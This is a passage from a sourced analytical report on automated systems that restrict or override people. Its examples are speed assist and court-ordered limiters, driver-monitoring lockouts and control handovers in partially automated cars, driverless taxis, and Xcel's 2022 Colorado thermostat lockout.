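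The size and direction of an error matter too. Reading the limit as too low causes a false intervention, and reading it as too high causes a missed one. The Tesla was usually wrong by 10 mph, while the BMW made fewer but larger errors. Awan (2026) reports in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* that all three cars sometimes displayed limits that do not exist in Britain, such as 5 mph and 100 mph. Software could easily filter out these readings. They are dangerous when they also feed into adaptive cruise control, which sets the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, because the car may then brake or accelerate hard.

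Misreadings could reverse the Leeds ranking, because speed control, the more pleasant form, needs more accurate sign reading than a warning does. If a car travelling at 110 km/h on a motorway reads a 50 km/h sign from a side road, a warning sounds for five seconds, whereas speed control starts slowing the car in fast traffic until the driver overrides it.

A limiter can also feel wrong when it has read the speed limit correctly. In a first-person account for IIHS, the writer describes being startled when a limiter slowed the car on a bridge in Washington late at night, and realising only afterwards that the speed limit had dropped there.

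Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings, has already moved towards Thatcham's method. Its draft protocol (Euro NCAP, 2024) awards points for accuracy above 80% by distance and, separately, above 80% at changes of speed limit. Until 2025 its testers used a 100 km route, according to Euro NCAP's *On-road driving*. The new tests cover about 1,200 miles (1,900 km) in at least three countries, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. A car that does poorly earns fewer points but can still go on sale.

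### Which systems drivers switch off

Al-Ani told Auto Express that errors like the MG's are "exactly why people are turning the speed-limit assist off". Thatcham's test measured the errors but not how many drivers turn the assist off. The best available evidence on that comes from surveys, mostly about other systems.

The German Road Safety Council asked more than 500 truck drivers what they switch off. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) gives these shares:

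| System | Drivers who switch it off |
|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 56% |
| Speed assistance | 16% |
| Adaptive cruise control | 15% |
| Turning assistant | 8% |
| Emergency braking | 5% |

Emergency braking is the most forceful of these systems, yet fewer drivers disable it than any of the others. It acts very rarely, whereas lane keeping may act many times an hour, often when the driver is deliberately close to the line. Drivers seem to mind frequent or needless interventions more than strong ones, though they may also value emergency braking more. Just over half (53%) said that frequent warnings, errors and interventions distracted or annoyed them.

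ETSC puts more weight on a lack of training. About 32% of the drivers had received no briefing on the systems, and 45% had relied on colleagues. But the summary does not compare trained and untrained drivers, so it cannot show that training would lead drivers to keep the systems on, and a driver who understands lane keeping may still dislike it.

The 16% figure for speed assistance may not apply to cars. Trucks already have a device that caps their top speed, and the EU rules suspend ISA warnings just below that cap unless a sign sets the limit. A truck driver on a motorway may therefore hear few warnings.

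For car drivers, the largest survey is MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025), which the FIA, an international federation of motoring clubs, commissioned. Clubs sent the questionnaire to drivers, and 13,374 responded, 92% of them from Germany, Austria and Denmark. It covered adaptive cruise control and lane keeping but not ISA. Some 12.8% said they actively switch off adaptive cruise control, and 30.7% said they actively switch off lane keeping.

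These two figures are not quite comparable because drivers buy adaptive cruise control for comfort and turn it on when they want it, whereas EU law requires every new car to have lane keeping that turns on at every start. Still, respondents complained about how lane keeping performed, especially on country roads and in bad weather, where MdynamiX expects the greatest safety gains. Danish drivers, who knew the systems better, switched it off less often, but Denmark also has good roads and a different mix of cars, so the survey cannot show how much familiarity contributed.

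Respondents were frequent drivers with a strong interest in technology, and in both surveys people reported their own behaviour. Better data on ISA should exist, because the Commission's rules require carmakers to report the share of time or distance people drive with ISA on and how often they override it, with separate on-off figures for sound, vibration, pedal resistance and speed control. Authorities had to pass these reports on every six months for two years from July 2024. The reports could show whether drivers keep speed control on longer than a beeper, as the Leeds experiment predicted.

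### Limiters for convicted speeders

A system that drivers can override mainly helps people who speed by accident. Those who speed on purpose can override it or switch it off, much as people determined not to wear seat belts defeated the seat-belt interlock. Virginia has therefore taken the choice away from some of them. Since 1 July 2026, its courts have been able to order a limiter for people convicted of offences such as reckless driving and racing. If the driver was going more than 100 mph (161 km/h), the order is mandatory unless the court suspends the licence entirely, according to the Royal Examiner, a local news outlet.

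Under the Code of Virginia's *Establishment of Intelligent Speed Assistance Program*, offenders must fit the device to every vehicle they own and may not drive any vehicle without one. They must pay for it unless they cannot afford it. Tampering is a crime that can lead to jail. The device also keeps a log and must be able to send new data to the authorities within 24 hours, which is nearly the opposite of the EU's privacy rule.

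WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders* describes a demonstration of a speed-limiting device in which the driver pressed the accelerator to the floor. An alarm sounded, but the car stayed at 25 mph on one street and 45 mph on another. The device limits power and cannot brake.

Hurd (2026), in *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'*, reports that a manual override still lets drivers exceed the limit by 5 mph for 30 seconds, twice each time they start the car. The Royal Examiner instead describes a cap at about 10 mph over the limit. On Hurd's figures, each use puts the car at most 67 metres ahead of where it would be at the limit. That may help a driver merge, but it is of little use to someone rushing to a hospital. States can decide whether to activate the override button, according to Fortune, and the authorities receive an alert whenever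 someone presses it.

The device finds the limit from satellite positioning and a map, and some Virginia drivers have reported that it placed them on the wrong road. Hurd gives the example of a car on a 65 mph highway that the device places on a nearby 35 mph street. If the override is based on the limit the device has registered, the driver can reach only 40 mph for half a minute, while the traffic behind is moving at 65. An EU driver could keep up with traffic by pressing harder on the pedal. Virginia's statute requires devices to work "accurately and reliably" but sets no numerical standard.

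As with alcohol interlocks, one reason to accept that risk is that a court has already convicted the driver. The alternatives also have drawbacks, since many people keep driving on a suspended licence and jail is expensive. Offenders who can choose between a limiter and a licence that only lets them commute tend to take the limiter, so to them it is the less restrictive option, even though they can't override it.

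### Laws in force and results so far

Virginia was the first state to put such a programme fully into operation. Six more states enacted laws in 2026, according to *New York advocates and lawmakers honored for work on speed-limiter law* (2026), a report on Fingerlakes1.com: Arizona, Georgia, Hawaii, Illinois, Maryland and New York. Washington state and the District of Columbia had passed theirs earlier. The laws differ in whom they cover. Miletich reports in *Pritzker signs plan requiring speed control devices for reckless drivers* that Illinois requires a device after two offences in a year, and Hurd writes that New York City is the only part of New York state setting up a programme.

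Limiters may not yet be on the road even where a law has been enacted. In November 2026, Hurd described the programmes in Washington, Georgia, Illinois and Maryland, and one in New Mexico, as still being implemented.

Even in Virginia, the published results are only counts. Harmon (2026) reports in *Virginia reckless driving program installs 90 devices in first 3 months* that after three months, courts and officials had made 145 referrals and 90 devices were in use. By November, about 100 drivers had a device, and one offender had been caught trying to tamper with one.

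Those numbers are far too small to show an effect on crashes. If 100 drivers each cover 20,000 km a year, they drive 2 million km in total. Average American drivers have about one rear-end crash over that distance. Even if these drivers crash several times as often, Virginia would need many more drivers, or many years, to detect a change.

Speeds are easier to measure because the devices record them, but a car that cannot exceed the limit will obviously stay near it. It would be more useful to know whether offenders drive other cars without a limiter while theirs is fitted, and whether they speed again once the court lets them remove it.

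## Inattentive drivers, lockouts and the return of control

Unlike a speed limiter, which restricts someone who is driving, *partial automation* steers, accelerates and brakes for the driver, who must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Ford's BlueCruise works this way, as do Tesla's Autopilot and its more capable Full Self-Driving. BlueCruise also lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways, and Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that they have now covered a billion miles (1.6 billion km) this way.

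A driver who is supposed to supervise the car may not be doing so. *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) therefore classifies driving by what the driver is actually doing. The same car is in a different state depending on whether the driver is watching constantly, looking up now and then, or asleep. The paper cites an analysis of 18 experiments which found that the more a machine normally did for people, the worse they coped when it failed. Carmakers who want drivers to keep watching have to measure their attention and decide what the car should do when it lapses.

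### From the first alert to a stop

The fullest public account of such a system comes from NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board on two crashes. Both involved 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es. In hands-free mode, those cars respond to a driver who looks away as follows:

1. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's head and eyes.
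2. After five seconds of continuously looking away from the road, the driver gets an alert. It is a message on the instrument display if the driver is looking there, and a message with a chime if the driver is looking anywhere else.
3. A driver who got only the message and still doesn't look up hears a chime three seconds later.
4. The alerts become more urgent, with a continuous sound and a signal the driver can feel.
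5. The car brakes to 10 km/h, or to a complete stop if it cannot see the lane markings.

In the mode that requires hands on the wheel, the car also checks for steering force and gives its first warning after 15 seconds without detecting any. Ford has since released version 1.4 of BlueCruise.

At 120 km/h, a car covers 167 metres in the first five seconds and 267 metres by the time a driver who was looking at the instrument display hears a chime. The car only informs and warns until the last step, when it overrides the driver. That override is hard to call a false intervention if the driver has ignored every earlier alert.

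Stopping in a traffic lane can itself cause a crash, as it can when a car detects a drunk driver on the motorway. Both Mach-Es in the NTSB report killed people by running into stationary vehicles on a motorway. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports two other fatal crashes in the United States, both involving Teslas that were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from the public records, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cars had stopped because their drivers were inattentive. A car that could steer itself onto the hard shoulder before stopping would avoid most of this danger, but it would have to change lanes without a driver supervising.

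### Taking the feature away

Some systems also lock inattentive drivers out of the automation. The software that Tesla issued for a 2023 recall could suspend a driver's access to Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, if the driver repeatedly failed to pay attention. When IIHS rates such safeguards, it looks for a car that, if the driver ignores every alert, slows down and then keeps the automation off for the rest of the drive.

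An attention lockout is unusual because it withdraws help. Emergency braking acts when the driver has failed to, and an alcohol interlock keeps the car parked, but an attention lockout lets the driver continue without assistance. If it takes effect while the car is moving, a driver whom the system has just flagged as too inattentive to supervise the driving must take over all of it.

Whether that makes the road safer depends on why the driver was not watching. Suppose, for illustration, that an attentive driver who steers has a crash risk of 1, an inattentive driver in a car that steers itself has a risk of 10, and an inattentive driver who has to steer has a risk of 20. If a share q of locked-out drivers start paying attention because they now have to steer, the average risk after a lockout is:

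q × 1 + (1 − q) × 20

This is below 10 only if q is more than about 0.53. Someone who was reading messages will probably put the phone down, since it is hard to read and steer at once. Someone who is drunk or falling asleep may be no more alert than before, and no longer has the system that was keeping the car in its lane.

The Mach-E's camera cannot tell these drivers apart, because it detects distraction but not drowsiness or impairment. A separate Ford feature checks a person's steering for signs of drowsiness, so it is unavailable during hands-free driving, when a tired driver has the least to do.

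A lockout is less risky if it begins some time after the failure that triggers it. The car can keep steering until the driver has both hands on the wheel and is looking ahead, or it can slow down and stop before refusing to switch the automation back on. The lockout then works mostly as a deterrent, because drivers who value the automation have a reason to respond to early alerts if they know they could lose it.

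Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, describe a simulator experiment in which the automation failed without warning. Drivers who had been searching for symbols on a screen near the gear lever left their lane more often and took longer to take over than drivers who had only been reading road signs. Merat and Louw suggest that people should have less authority to take back control the longer the automation has been driving. They also ask whether a car that is working properly should hand control to an impaired driver who requests it.

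In Texas, a Tesla Model 3 ran into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the driver had overridden the automation by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, identifies the system as Full Self-Driving and reports that NHTSA is also investigating.

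### Who starts the handover and who drives afterwards

Researchers sort changes of control by who starts them and who is driving when they are over:

| Who starts it | Who drives afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Driver | The driver takes hold of the wheel and steers |
| Driver | Automation | The driver switches on BlueCruise |
| Automation | Driver | The car asks the driver to take over, or a lockout ends its steering |
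| Automation | Automation | The car brakes by itself because the driver has ignored every alert |

Lu and colleagues count six types, because they also separate the changes that a driver has to start from those that are optional.

Handing control to a driver who did not ask for it is the riskiest of these, since the driver may not know what is happening on the road. In one experiment in Lu's 2020 dissertation, *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, 34 people watched video clips of traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds and then reconstructed where the other cars had been. They judged the number of cars better after longer clips, but the improvement levelled off somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds. In a second experiment, 32 people had to choose whether to brake, swerve left, swerve right or do nothing. They chose correctly only 75% of the time when there was a hazard ahead and they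 had watched for 9 seconds.

At 120 km/h, a car travels about 300 metres in nine seconds, so one that requests help only after detecting a hazard will often do so too late. Lu tested asking drivers to look at the road before asking them to drive. Forty-one people used a simulated car that approached zebra crossings. In one version, the car asked them to monitor the road 12 seconds before each crossing, and asked them to take over only if pedestrians stepped out, 5 seconds before it would have hit them. In the other version, drivers got only the takeover request. With the early request, they handled the takeover better, reported a lower workload and trusted the car more.

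The early request barely inconveniences the driver if it turns out to be unnecessary, because the driver only has to look up. But it works only for hazards that the car can predict, such as a crossing on a map, so it doesn't help with a stationary car in the middle lane, which no map would show.

### An experiment on handing over the wheel

Once a driver has agreed to take over, the car can stop steering at once or reduce its help gradually. Maggi, Romano and Carsten (2020), in *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving*, tested whether the best method depends on who started the handover. Sixteen people each made 12 handovers in a driving simulator at the University of Leeds. Before each handover, the car drove itself for about five minutes while participants searched for arrows on a laptop beside them, so they were not watching the road.

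In some trials, a recorded voice asked them to take over. In the others, they had to take over on their own initiative once they had finished 280 searches. They did so by putting their hands on the wheel and pressing a button, and the car then used one of four strategies:

- *Immediate*: the driver had full control of the steering at once.
- *Delayed*: the car kept steering strongly towards the centre of the lane for a while, then stopped helping.
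- *Delayed-assisted*: the car did the same, but afterwards resisted if the driver steered towards a car in the blind spot.
- *Assisted*: the car helped only if the driver was about to leave the lane, and afterwards resisted steering towards a car in the blind spot.

This first phase lasted 2, 7 or 15 seconds. The driver then had to change lanes, sometimes with a car in the blind spot. Cruise control managed the speed throughout, so the handover involved only the steering.

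| Average result | Driver started | Automation started |
|---|---|---|
| Time before requesting control | 9.5 s | 5.0 s |
| Steering effort when the car steered strongly | 146 | 100 |
| Time spent looking at the road when the car steered strongly | 74% | 65% |
| Mental workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Comfort, from 1 to 10 | 6.4 | 6.7 |

When the car was also steering strongly, drivers who had started the handover themselves put 46% more effort into the wheel than those prompted by the car. When the car gave little or no help, who had started the handover made no significant difference. The simplest explanation is that people who decide to take over expect to be in charge and push back if the car keeps steering, while those prompted by the car are more willing to let it guide them.

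Maggi and colleagues conclude that the automation should keep more authority during a handover it started, but that this harms performance and comfort when the driver started the handover. Their results support only part of this. The extra effort is good evidence that drivers were struggling against the automation for control of the wheel, but the differences in comfort and in how much drivers looked at the road were not statistically significant. Questionnaires on trust and acceptance were inconclusive.

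Keeping authority with the car did not always help when the car had started the handover, either. Under the delayed strategy, half the drivers wandered more within their lane after the assistance ended. The researchers suspect that these drivers thought the car was still in charge and let it steer until the assistance suddenly stopped. The two strategies that continued with some assistance reduced the problem. Fading the assistance out gradually seems to help, and strong steering that ends abruptly can be worse than it looks while it is active.

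Drivers crashed less when they had more time, whoever had started the handover. With 15 seconds between taking the wheel and changing lanes, the crash rate was 50% lower than with 2 seconds and about a third lower than with 7. Drivers could not see the blind spot well in this simulator, so they had to tell from the feel of the wheel that a car was there.

The study was small, and the driver-started handovers were artificial because drivers took over when a counter ran out rather than when they disliked what the car was doing. A driver who grabs the wheel in alarm might steer against the car much harder. Still, the pattern fits the earlier experiment on haptic shared control. For attention lockouts, which the automation always starts, the study is a reason to withdraw help slowly and keep some protection in place afterwards.

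### Alerts that a glance can satisfy

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda at 120 km/h on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, and killed its driver. The Ford's driver had been following directions to a charging station on the central screen. NTSB reconstructed where he looked during the last five seconds:

| Where the driver looked | For how long |
|---|---|
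| Central screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

The car gave no alert in those five seconds because any look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds restarted the five-second timer. Its software rated the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence. He had received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash and looked up after each one. He looked away for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds.

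The alerts therefore worked as Ford had designed them, but the system only required the driver to turn his eyes forward for a moment, and he needed longer than that to recognise a stationary car in the dark.

Euro NCAP uses a stricter test for its top safety ratings. The car must alert a driver who looks away for 3 seconds, or whose short glances away add up to 10 seconds within any 30. Only a look of at least 2 seconds at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver would have exceeded the limit under this test, and none of his last three glances at the road would have reset the count. An extra alert still might not have saved the Honda's driver, since the first two had little effect.

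The second crash happened eight days later in Philadelphia. A Mach-E travelling at 72 mph (117 km/h) in a 45 mph zone hit two stationary cars and killed their drivers. The Mach-E's driver was impaired by alcohol and had probably been using a phone. For the last five seconds before the crash, the camera had recorded her looking at the windscreen while holding what looked like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators tested a similar car with another driver. When he looked straight at a phone held in the same place, the system consistently recorded that he was watching the road.

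Neither car braked before the impact. At speeds above 65 mph (105 km/h), Ford's cruise control is set not to slow down for stationary vehicles, to avoid false braking for signs and bridges. Its emergency braking was also unlikely to recognise a stationary car at that speed in the dark. The driver was therefore the only protection against this hazard, and this is another case where a driver was responsible for more than they could handle. The manual does not specifically say that cruise control ignores stationary vehicles above 65 mph.

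### What the field evidence shows

NTSB summarises several studies on real roads, including work by IIHS, in which drivers were more likely to do other things, such as handling a phone, when partial automation was on than when they drove themselves. They also looked away from the road for longer. A 2024 IIHS study found that Nissan and BMW models with partial automation did not have lower crash rates than similar ones that had only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so the result is limited evidence about newer systems with better cameras, but it undercuts the argument that even distracted drivers should keep the feature because it makes driving safer.

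There is less evidence on whether stricter monitoring helps. In 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all of its vehicles on US roads, to make sure drivers paid attention when using Autopilot. Three years later Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the transport secretary about 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). He asked whether NHTSA had checked how well the safeguards work when drivers cover the cabin camera or wear hats and sunglasses to defeat it.

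The videos show that some drivers still fall asleep at the wheel after the recall. They aren't enough to tell whether the recall reduced the problem, because nobody knows how many sleeping drivers go unfilmed or how many the new alerts have woken.

NHTSA has two larger investigations of Full Self-Driving, but they are mainly about how the system drives. One, opened in October 2025, covers 2.9 million cars and more than 50 reports of traffic violations, as well as several crashes. The other, which NHTSA escalated in March 2026, covers 3.2 million cars and concerns whether the system fails to detect problems or warn drivers in poor visibility. This also matters for handovers, because a driver cannot take over in time if the system does not detect its own loss of visibility.

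*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported the crashes in November from heavily redacted federal records. A record that automation was engaged does not establish that it caused the crash or that the driver was inattentive.

Comparing carmakers by their crash reports would be misleading because they don't all learn of crashes in the same way. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents to NHTSA under a rule for partly automated cars, about 85% of the total, while Ford reported 35. But Tesla learns of most crashes from data its cars transmit, whereas Ford found out about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum.

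In March 2026, NTSB recommended that Ford's new cars add up repeated short distractions, distinguish between a driver looking at the road and one looking at a phone in front of it, and keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use. Drivers can currently turn the braking off and still drive hands-free. NTSB can only recommend changes, and Ford said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration", as Shepardson reported for Reuters. US regulators have also escalated their own BlueCruise investigation, according to Carscoops. Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported in March that the case had no trial date.

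The United States still has no performance standard for driver monitoring. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026, whether or not the car has partial automation.

### Passengers with no controls

Driverless taxis have no driver who could become inattentive. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, in the Cybercab, which has no permanently fitted steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will examine how Tesla certified that the car meets federal safety standards, and how far the company relied on deciding that some of those standards do not apply to the car.

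A passenger in such a car can choose where to go but not how to get there. In a taxi from Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, passengers can change the destination in an app, press a button to ask the car to pull over, or call a support agent. They cannot steer, brake or set the speed, and when they ask to stop, the car chooses the place. This makes sense on a fast road, since a passenger who has been reading for ten minutes cannot judge the traffic well.

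The same restriction can leave a passenger stuck when the car itself makes the mistake. In December 2024 Mike Johns, on his way to an airport in Arizona, filmed his Waymo driving in circles around a car park. He phoned support from the back seat, and the car kept circling while the representative tried to help. Waymo put the delay at about five minutes. Nobody was hurt, but neither Johns nor the representative could make the car stop during that time.

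An immediate stop would have been safe in a car park at low speed. Designers could let passengers stop the car at once below some speed, say 15 km/h, and have the car look for a safe place to stop at higher speeds. A mistaken stop by a passenger would then do little harm.

Speed is harder for a passenger to influence. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast past schools. The agency is still evaluating the petition, which includes three links to videos, and the file lists no crashes or injuries. The people most at risk are outside the car. A driver who noticed the children could ease off the accelerator, but a Cybercab passenger has no pedal to release.

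## The Colorado thermostat lockout of 2022

On the afternoon of 30 August 2022, with temperatures above 90°F (32°C), Xcel Energy took control of the air conditioning in about 22,000 Colorado households and blocked them from changing the setting for several hours. They had all joined AC Rewards, a programme that pays customers to let Xcel adjust their thermostats when electricity is scarce. A Cybercab passenger can see before getting in that the car has no pedals, but these households were used to being able to override Xcel's changes.

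Tony Talarico was trying to cool his partner's house in Arvada, near Denver, when he found the thermostat stuck at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C) and displaying a message about an "energy emergency". According to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*, dozens of customers described similar experiences on social media, and some reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C).

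A setting of 79°F does not explain an 88°F house, because the air conditioner should keep running until the house cools to 79. Some homes may have had higher settings, or air conditioners too weak for the weather. Xcel may also have switched some compressors off and on at fixed intervals, which its Minnesota terms allow.

The lockout was the first time in the programme's six years that customers could not override an adjustment. Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, blamed it on an unexpected outage in Pueblo combined with hot weather and heavy air conditioning use. 9NEWS's *Xcel took over thermostats of thousands of customers for the first time* reports that Xcel also said it was not selling power out of state that day. The programme had 22,190 participants in Colorado, about 1.5% of Xcel's customers there. Each received $100 for joining and $25 a year afterwards.

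### How demand response works

AC Rewards is a form of *demand response*, in which a utility gets customers to change when or how much electricity they use. Supply and demand on a grid must always match. O'Connor (2026) explains to Colorado's legislators in *Electricity Demand Response* that too much demand can damage equipment and cause long blackouts. Utilities can meet the peaks with extra power plants, but those plants are expensive and stand idle most of the year.

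With a smart thermostat, a typical demand response event goes like this:

1. The utility expects a shortage and chooses a period, usually in the late afternoon.
2. The thermostat cools the house more than usual beforehand (*pre-cooling*).
3. When the event begins, the thermostat raises its set point by a few degrees, so the air conditioner runs less while the house slowly warms up.
4. Anyone who gets too hot can change the setting, which ends the event for that home.
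5. Afterwards the thermostat returns to its normal schedule.

In the summer of 2020, Xcel called 15 events in Colorado, each lasting four or six hours. It raised set points by 4°F (2.2°C) after two hours of pre-cooling.

Each home saves little power. Google's *One click away* (2024) reports that the company's thermostat customers at a Michigan utility saved an average of 0.9 kilowatts per event. At that rate, Xcel's 22,190 participants would save about 20 megawatts in total, or about 16 if a fifth of them overrode the event.

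Overrides can also increase demand on the grid, as well as cancel the saving. Air conditioners normally switch on and off at different times, but one in a house that has warmed by several degrees runs continuously until the house is cool again. If thousands of people override within the same half hour, their homes may use more power than if there had been no event. Overrides are also likely when the grid is most strained, because the same heat makes people uncomfortable. A programme with too many overrides may face penalties for poor performance, according to *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019).

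Eric Paulson of South Dakota's Public Utilities Commission raised this problem three years before the lockout, when he asked Xcel Energy whether all customers could opt out at the same time. Xcel replied in *Data Request No. 2-5* (2019) that they could in ordinary events but not in mandatory ones, which it could call if the regional grid operator required them. Paulson also asked why customers who could opt out should be paid at all. Xcel's *Data Request No. 1-22* (2019) says the company would track opt-outs and could remove customers who abused them.

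### How often people override

Estimates of override rates mostly fall between 20% and 35%, but they do not all measure the same thing. *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (2025) cites a 2017 figure of up to 30% of households. *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* instead counts how often users overrode the utility's control, which was 35% of the time in data donated by owners of ecobee thermostats. These overrides raised consumption during peak periods. People who donate their data may be unusually interested in their thermostats. In *Effects of occupant thermostat override behavior on residential demand response*, a simulation of winter events based on 701 Quebec households, occupants overrode about 21% of the time.

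Discomfort is a leading cause of overrides, but people also override to control their expenses or the timing of activities at home, or to decide for themselves. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data*, a study of about 5,000 American households, found that indoor and outdoor temperature, housing type and a household's earlier overrides influenced whether it overrode again. People can also react quickly. In the model that *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* built from 27,764 thermostats, people who changed the setting by 2°F did so after about 30 minutes on average, and those who changed it by 8°F did so after about 15.

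The consultancy Guidehouse surveyed participants in the Colorado programme during the 2020 season and estimated an opt-out rate of 20%, according to Xcel Energy's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022). Only 44% of respondents knew about an event, and 44% of those said they had opted out. Guidehouse assumed that nobody else had. Most of those who opted out had noticed the event because the house got warmer, so the rate may be high among people who knew just because they were the ones who felt uncomfortable. But the high rate also gives utilities a reason not to announce events too prominently.

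Guidehouse also sent a survey to 83 participants on a day without an event. Many of them still reported a change in comfort (34% in one part of the evaluation, "nearly half" in another), so some of the discomfort reported after real events probably has other causes, such as the weather. At the end of the season, 95% of respondents recalled at least some change in comfort during events, yet about 90% said they were likely to stay in the programme. These people could opt out whenever they wanted, so their willingness to stay is weak evidence of how they would react to being locked out of their thermostats.

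### Did customers consent?

Xcel defended the lock by pointing out that the programme was voluntary and that customers had agreed to give up some control in return for money. This justifies the lock only if customers joined freely and understood what they were agreeing to, the payment covered the lock, and their agreement was enough for everyone in the house, even in dangerous heat.

Colorado's customers joined freely, but this is not true of every such programme. Techdirt's *Colorado Residents Lose Control Of Their ‘Smart’ Thermostats* reports that some Texans whose homes warmed up overnight in 2021 had unknowingly joined a similar programme by entering a sweepstake. Leaving can also cost money. Xcel Energy's *Data Request No. 1-24* (2019) states that customers who left within 12 months would lose their $75 sign-up credit.

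It is less clear whether customers understood the terms. *A utility company locked thousands of customers out of their smart thermostats* (Calma, 2022) reports that Xcel's website warned that an emergency might cause "a control event that cannot be overridden". Xcel Energy's *Program Terms for Minnesota Residential Customers*, filed in 2019, distinguish "Voluntary Events" from "Mandatory Events". In Minnesota, Xcel may call a mandatory event only after a Level 2 alert, which means a supplier can no longer meet its customers' expected demand, and it must notify customers by email.

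But Talarico said he had no idea that a lock was possible, and six years of events had given customers no reason to expect one. They did not know the ordinary terms well either. When Guidehouse surveyed 54 new participants in 2020, only 10% expected events during the hours given on the website, and over half expected a change of 2 to 3°F instead of 4°F. Few customers are likely to have remembered a clause about a lock when one had never happened. In September 2021, less than a year before the lock, Guidehouse advised Xcel Energy to describe events more openly in its marketing, but also to "promote customer control of devices".

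Xcel paid the same $25 to a customer who overrode several events a year, unless it removed them from the programme, as to one who never did, so the payment was not specifically for accepting the lock. Xcel could have offered a lower rate to customers who kept the override and a higher one to those who gave it up in emergencies. Customers would then have had to think about the lock when they signed up, and Xcel would have learned how much money they wanted in return for accepting it.

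The person who signed up also decided for everyone else at home. Participating households averaged about three occupants in Guidehouse's survey. If one person in each had signed up, the lock applied to roughly 44,000 people who had not. The Minnesota terms require customers to make a reasonable attempt to keep others away from the thermostat. A household needs a way to settle disagreements, but a partner or child who is too hot has not agreed to the lock by living with the account holder.

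Heat also endangers some occupants more than others. Calma points out that prolonged heat can cause illness and death, especially at night, and kills more Americans than any other kind of weather. Four hours at 79°F is a minor nuisance for most healthy adults, but 88°F could be dangerous for a frail older person or a baby. Someone's health can change after they sign up. The Minnesota terms set no maximum indoor temperature and make no exception for illness. Guidehouse had suggested a temperature threshold in 2021, and Xcel promised to analyze the idea further in April 2022, four months before the lockout.

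Consent is therefore a good defence of ordinary events, which anyone in the house can end by touching the thermostat, but a much weaker defence of the lock. The lock removed the manual override, which had also protected people who had not read the terms, had not signed them or had fallen ill since enrolling.

### Locked thermostats or blackouts

The best argument for the lock is that it helps prevent outages, and this holds whether or not occupants consented to it. If demand exceeds supply, the utility has to cut somebody off, and Xcel Energy (2025) has described its last resort as rotating outages of up to an hour. An outage stops air conditioners altogether, along with fans, refrigerators and medical equipment, even for people who never joined a programme. Someone who overrides a thermostat gets all the benefit of a cooler house but bears only a tiny share of the added risk of an outage.

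Xcel overrode Talarico to protect other people, and Slavkovik and colleagues would not let a user insist in that case either. Talarico was right that the house was hot, whereas in a conflict between a car and its driver, the car may have detected a mistake by the driver.

But the lock should be credited only with the reduction in demand beyond what an event that people can leave would achieve. If 20% of participants would have overridden their thermostats, the lock kept about 4,400 unwilling households in the event and reduced demand by about 4 megawatts. If cutting power to a home reduces demand by 3 kilowatts, Xcel would have to cut off about 1,300 homes at a time, or 5,300 over four hours, to get the same reduction from one-hour outages. The choice would then be between keeping 4,400 households warmer than they want for four hours and leaving 5,300 without power for one hour each.

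Most people would probably choose the lock, though not by a wide margin. A higher override rate raises both numbers in proportion. The case for the lock gets stronger if overriding homes also use extra power to catch up. It also gets stronger if the grid is close to a wider failure, because operators then need to know exactly how much demand they can remove.

The same figures support making exceptions. If one in ten of the unwilling households could opt out because of illness or a dangerously hot house, Xcel would lose only about 0.4 megawatts. Households could claim an exception with a phone call or a button on the thermostat, although some would claim one they did not need.

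Xcel could also drop the lock and recruit more people instead. With a fifth of participants opting out, it would need about 5,500 more households to save another 4 megawatts, and it signed up over 6,300 new participants in the first nine months of 2022. A lock could reduce the total saving if it discourages people from joining. Other utilities told Guidehouse that fear of losing control was the biggest barrier to enrolment.

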